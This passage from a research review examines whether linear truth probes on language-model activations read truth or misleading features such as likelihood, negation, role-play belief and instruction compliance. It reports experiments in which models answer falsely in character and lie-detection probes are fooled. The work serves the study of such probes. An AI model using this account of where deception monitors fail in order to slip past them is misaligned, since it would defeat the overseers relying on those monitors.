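Ferrando and colleagues found a somewhat clearer signal in a 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma. Among questions the model did not decline to answer, they looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers before the answer began. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature is therefore closer to a signal for lack of support, since a sentence can lack support even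 if every name in it is familiar. However, 0.73 is well below the scores for recognising familiar names.

### Statements that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish the four explanations by testing a three-class probe on statements for which their predictions differ. The table shows whether the probe would label each statement "neither" under each explanation, assuming that sentences about non-existent people and places have no truth value and that the model has learned where Székesfehérvár is.

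| Statement | Strange words | Unknown entities | Lack of support | No truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The city of Székesfehérvár is located in Hungary" | yes | no | no | no |
| "The player Wilson Brown was born in San Francisco" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Napoleon sneezed on his tenth birthday" | no | no | yes | no |
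| "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" | no | no | no | yes |

The last three test statements are made up of familiar words but are, in one sense or another, neither true nor false. The Székesfehérvár statement tests the probe on a true statement about a rare name.

Dies and colleagues have the material for the Bikini Bottom test, but they used it for a different experiment. Their probe learns only "true" and "not true", and its training examples already include fictional statements. They could test the explanations by training the is-neither probe on invented names alone and then running it on the fictional statements, which are public. If it labelled most of them "true" or "false", it would not be detecting missing truth values. If it labelled them "neither", unfamiliarity would be a less likely explanation, though the probe might have picked up some other oddity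 of fictional text.

The closest evidence on true statements about rare names is indirect. Dies and colleagues grouped the true statements that lost their label under at least one relabelling, and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe what each group had in common. Rare or archaic words, such as "nard" and "rooftree", were a theme in 19 of the 21 models, and rare places, such as Elixku in China, were a theme in six. This suggests that true statements with unusual words often lie near the probe's boundary. But the instructions mentioned rarity and familiarity as patterns to look for, so Claude may have reported them too readily. Brzezinka's comparison of obscure and invented names addresses this issue more directly, but it used questions, not true statements.

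The rare-name test requires that the model know where a place such as Elixku is, because otherwise "neither" is the right label by the support definition. Ferrando and colleagues used a filter that requires a model to get at least two facts about an entity right, which would help to find rare names the model knows. Checking the particular fact in each statement would be better still.

Unsupported statements in familiar words are easier to find. The models that Dies and colleagues tested came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so researchers can use later events, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest. Matches between well-known football teams would work well, because the names are familiar but the results can't have been in the training data. For each match, the experiment could include a true statement that the actual winner won and a false one that the loser did. A probe for lack of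 support should label both statements "neither", at least when the teams are evenly matched, while a probe for unfamiliar names should not.

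## Which misleading features does abstention expose, and which does it miss?

Instead of truth, a probe might respond to unfamiliar names, how likely the text is, whether it contains "not", whether people commonly believe it, what came before it, or whether it obeys an instruction. Statements that are neither true nor false can expose such a feature only if it pushes them to one side of the probe's boundary. If it leaves them in the middle, the probe abstains as it should, and the test doesn't reveal that the probe is responding to the wrong feature.

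Whether abstention exposes a misleading feature depends largely on whether the feature has an opposite. A probe that measures belief against disbelief can abstain on the Staakess sentence, because nobody believes or disbelieves it. A probe that detects only belief labels both that sentence and "Paris is in Peru" as "false", because nobody believes either one. Similarly, a probe that detects only whether a statement is true will group statements that are neither true nor false with the false ones.

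Nearly all the experiments below used statements or answers that were right or wrong. Their results show which features probes read, but we must mostly infer how those probes would respond to statements that are neither true nor false.

### Likely text

Developers train language models to predict text, so a truth probe may instead measure how likely a statement is as text. Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

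They used this reversal as a test. They collected 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. These likelihood probes did well on translations but did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated translations than probes trained on the city statements alone. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond likelihood, but a probe trained on data where truth and likelihood coincide doesn't have to use it.

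Steering a model doesn't settle whether a probe has found truth or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along a mean-difference direction learned from likely and unlikely text, and got 70% of the full effect in making the model treat false translations as true. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations, so a change in either could produce much the same result.

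Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell created the false statements in an early, widely used dataset by inserting wrong values at random, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) made false statements more plausible by using perplexity to choose the wrong values. Perplexity is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the likeliest 10% of versions, and drew the false version from those with a perplexity below 1.1 times that of the true one.

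On Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on the original statements averaged 83% accuracy across five subjects in the original data and 74% on the new statements. The new false statements often had a higher likelihood than the true ones, so a probe that relied only on likelihood should have scored 50% or less. But accuracy on animals fell from 79% to 58%, so much of the probe's original accuracy on that subject may have come from detecting implausibility.

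Probes did much worse on the model's own answers to trivia questions, with average accuracies of 56% to 59%. Servedio and colleagues used only questions that the model got right in about half of ten attempts. This makes right and wrong answers about equally likely, but it also selects questions on which the model's support is divided. By the support definition, many of these answers may be neither true nor false for the model. A selective probe would abstain on those, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence against the probes than it appears.

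*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in wording also weaken the separation between true and false statements, across several probing methods, model families and datasets. Its explanation is that a model's assessment of truthfulness depends partly on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data.

A probe that tracked likelihood or this kind of resemblance would probably label the Staakess sentence "false". Dies and colleagues found that invented names were far less probable than real ones. The negated sentence contains the same unlikely names, so the probe would tend to label it "false" too. Testing for abstention therefore exposes a probe that tracks likelihood. However, Russell would accept "false" for the Staakess sentence and, on one reading, for its negation. True statements that the model has learned but assigns low probability are a cleaner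 test, because "false" is the wrong label for them on any theory.

### Statements with "not"

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Performance stayed poor when the training data also included the affirmative versions of all the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

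Lennart Bürger and colleagues replied in 2024 with a method known as TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They argued that models represent truth along two directions, and that only one of them works in the same way with and without "not". A simplified version of their account is

h = m + tG + tpP

where m is an average activation, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction and P is the polarity-sensitive one. For affirmative statements, p is 1, so true and false statements differ along G + P, and a mean-difference probe learns that direction. For negated statements they differ along G − P. If G and P are at right angles, the probe's scores, measured from the score of m, are:

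- t(|G|² + |P|²) for affirmative statements
- t(|G|² − |P|²) for negated ones

The probe therefore reverses its verdicts on negated statements whenever P is longer than G.

Poulis and colleagues later showed that the balance between the general and polarity-sensitive directions changes from layer to layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 0.10. Treating these figures as squared lengths gives a score of 0.48 for a true affirmative statement and −0.28 for a true negated one. Real probes from layers 4 to 10 did rank almost all false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction became dominant. Poulis and colleagues conclude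 that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

Abstention could easily miss this fault. If a statement that is neither true nor false has no truth signal, t is 0 and so are both terms. The score then falls near the boundary and the probe abstains, even though the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

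P might also represent something simpler than polarity. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. The product tp is +1 for both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so association would behave exactly like P. Staakess and Marbate have no association, so a probe that read this feature might label a sentence about them "false" with or without "not". Under either account, researchers can find the fault directly by testing the probe on true and false statements containing "not".

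### Common belief

Common belief is harder to separate from truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so they acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Popular misconceptions and obscure facts would both expose a probe that measured whether people believe a statement instead of whether it is true. The probe would label popular misconceptions "true", and it would wrongly abstain on obscure facts, such as which country a small town is in, because almost nobody has an opinion on them. In both cases, researchers must first check that the model has the right information, since otherwise they would be testing the model's knowledge and not the probe.

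Some versions of the problem may be impossible to remove. Researchers label statements by consulting reference works and experts, so a probe for what experts believe would match the researchers' labels everywhere. For the same reason, researchers can't build a dataset of truths that every informed person rejects.

### What comes before the statement

Researchers usually test probes on isolated statements, but people who monitor a model will apply them to long texts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a preceding premise changes a probe's score for a hypothesis. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the hypothesis is about when New York's days are shortest.

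Relevant premises should change the score, and they did. On Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The researchers then replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences. For each hypothesis, they divided the resulting change in the score by the change that the real premise caused:

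| Training data for the probe | Random characters | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Hypotheses with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |

A value of 1 means that the irrelevant text moved the score as far as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the value, partly because it made the probe respond more strongly to relevant premises.

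The premises in their second dataset describe pictures that the model can't see. Without its premise, "The children are wet" is unsupported, yet it still has a label. A probe trained on such statements has to find hints in the wording, because the activations can't contain the answer. One probe reached 63% accuracy on this dataset while hardly responding to the premises.

Earlier falsehoods also affect what a model writes. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about the languages that people speak. In one comparison, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower when the preceding sentences were false instead of true. Shifting the activations along the truth direction tended to raise it again. The truth direction may therefore reflect how reliable the passage has been so far, as well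 as whether the current sentence is true.

If a probe is influenced by the truth of the preceding sentences, it might label a statement that is neither true nor false as "true" after several true sentences and "false" after several false ones. Testing the statement on its own would miss this error. Researchers could place the Staakess sentence after true, false and scrambled text and check that the probe abstains each time. The added text should not mention Staakess, because a story that puts the city in Marbate could make the sentence true or false within that story.

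### Role-play and instructions

In September 2026, Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most thorough test of competing features. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five were real-world types, such as an astrologer, five were historical, such as a medieval physician, and five came from fiction. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

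In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so every false answer comes after a role-play prompt and every true one after an assistant prompt. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test removes this cue by placing both answers after the role-play prompt. The true answer is then out of character, less likely and contrary to the instruction.

Three further tests each set truth against one feature:

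- Likelihood: the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most earlier answers are wrong. By the final question, the wrong answer has nearly all the probability.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves her free to give either answer. The correct answer contradicts her belief.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct answer uses round brackets and the wrong one uses square brackets. Other questions swap the two formats.

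The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Plain facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
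| A similar contrast, without truth labels | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (yes or no) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (yes or no) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
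| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compliance misled probes more than likelihood, the feature usually suspected. The probe trained on plain facts scored 0.98 when truth conflicted with likelihood, but 0.07 when truth conflicted with an instruction. Only one earlier probe scored above chance on compliance, and it ranked every answer the wrong way round on persona belief.

The new probe is trained on plain facts in chat format, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction is to answer "No" to every question, the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is labeled true. Adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00. A version trained only on cities and translations did equally well, so the improvement doesn't depend on adding chemistry.

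The new probe did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, with both answers after the role-play prompt, it scored 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.99 for a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models encode well-documented fictional worlds together with facts about the real one. It is also unclear whether some of these questions have an answer. For example, the dataset requires a yes or a no to whether a winged horse is a living animal.

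These tests define a lie as a departure from the model's default answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which that answer was wrong. This was sensible for lie detection, but it means the data can't separate truth from the assistant's usual opinion.

A probe that reads persona belief or compliance may well abstain on an isolated Staakess sentence, because the sentence contains no character and no instruction. But suppose a user orders the model to say that Staakess is in Marbate. A compliance probe would probably score the model's statement as true if the model obeys, and as false if it names another invented country instead. Neither statement is true or false, so the difference in scores would expose the fault. The new probe needs this test too, since its training data contain only true and false answers.

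### Length and style

A model's right and wrong answers can also differ in length or phrasing. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training a probe to judge whether the word fits. An answer's length alone then doesn't help the probe, because "True" and "False" follow long and short answers equally often.

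Small neural networks were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other collections. On Gemma 2 2B, the new labels raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74 on one and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the other, while ordinary labels did slightly better on the original trivia. Across three models, the new method did better in five of six such comparisons. It also read a different token from the ordinary method, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

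The method doesn't remove length as completely as the researchers state. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that labels "True" as correct for short answers and "False" as correct for long ones would be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. A linear probe can't combine length with the word "True" or "False" in this way unless the model has already done so, but a neural network can.

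Testing for abstention should expose a probe that relies on length or style. A statement with a made-up name can have the same length and style as a true or false one, so such a probe would have no basis for abstaining on it. The method also offers a new way to abstain. If a statement has a truth-value gap, neither "True" nor "False" fits it, so the probe should give a low score in both cases.

The evaluation would currently penalise a probe that abstains on statements that are neither true nor false. When asked about obscure people and things, models often replied by asking what the user meant. The automatic labels counted these replies as wrong answers, although a request for clarification has no truth value.

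### A truth signal without style or frequency cues

Even a probe that reads a real truth signal might fail to abstain. Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model to study how such a signal could arise when style and word frequency don't indicate what is true. Each training sequence has a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Peru, Lima". In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest the researchers replace both at random. Because the errors occur together, a model that registers whether the first attribute is correct can better predict the second. Falsehoods cluster in real text too. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance.

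In their main experiments, a one-layer model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The simplest version of the mechanism compares what the model has stored with what the text states:

d = (stored attribute − stated attribute) + (subject that the stated attribute belongs to − stated subject)

Each term is a vector. If the pair is correct, the terms cancel and d is zero. If the pair is wrong, four different vectors remain and d is longer. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, which turns this difference in the length of d into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

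Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test unknown subjects, but we can use the formula to estimate what would happen. We assume that all vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the model has learned nothing about invented names, so those names contribute nothing to d.

| Pair | Vectors left in d | Squared length of d |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | none | 0 |
| France, Lima | four | 4 |
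| An invented country, Lima | two | 2 |
| An invented country, an invented capital | none | 0 |

The wholly invented pair looks exactly like a correct one because the model detects no mismatch. A probe would label it "true", even though the signal it reads arose from tracking correct and incorrect pairs. The half-invented pair falls between the correct and incorrect ones, so a probe with a suitable abstention band might abstain on it. This is only a hypothesis, because real models are far more complicated and split invented names into familiar pieces. Researchers could test it by comparing the half-invented "Staakess is located in Peru" with the wholly invented "Staakess is located in Marbate".

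The toy model doesn't separate truth from common belief, because its correct attribute is the one that appears most often with the subject in the training data. A falsehood that most of the text repeated would count as true.

### Which features abstention would catch

The table's second column reports measurements on true and false statements or answers. The last two columns give inferences about isolated statements that are neither true nor false.

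| Feature | Measured effect on probes | Inferred verdict on a neither statement | Would abstention expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | AUROC as low as 0.26 when it conflicts with truth | Usually "false" | Yes |
| Polarity | Near-complete reversal on negated statements in early layers | None, or "false" if the probe reads association | Not reliably |
| Common belief | Standard datasets don't separate it from truth | None, if the probe measures belief against disbelief | No |
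| Earlier text | Random characters can move scores as far as a relevant premise | Depends on the earlier text | Only if the test varies that text |
| A character's belief | AUROC as low as 0 when it conflicts with truth | None, without a character | No |
| Compliance | AUROC of 0.03 to 0.39 for all but one earlier probe on Llama 3.3 70B | None, without an instruction | No |
| Length and style | Indirect: probes transferred better after researchers tried to remove these cues | "True" or "false", depending on the form | Yes |

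### Tests to run alongside abstention

Abstention is therefore most useful against features that invented statements share with ordinary ones, such as length, or conspicuously lack, such as likelihood. The others require true and false statements on which the feature points the wrong way. At a minimum, a truth probe should also face:

- negated statements, at the layer where it will be used
- true statements that the model finds unlikely, and likely false ones
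- popular misconceptions and obscure facts on which the model has the right information
- the same statements after true, false and irrelevant text
- correct answers that break an instruction or contradict a character's belief, and wrong answers that do the opposite

Researchers should then add statements that are neither true nor false to the last two tests, because a probe may abstain on the Staakess sentence when it appears by itself but still label it "true" when the model says it on request.

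Evaluations also need to report verdicts at a fixed threshold. AUROC compares scores only within a test, so if a role-play prompt raised every score by 5, the AUROC would stay the same. But statements that had fallen inside the abstention band would now count as "true".

Passing all these tests would not prove that a probe detects truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But it scored 0.17 when von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. They concluded that some other misleading feature was probably responsible.
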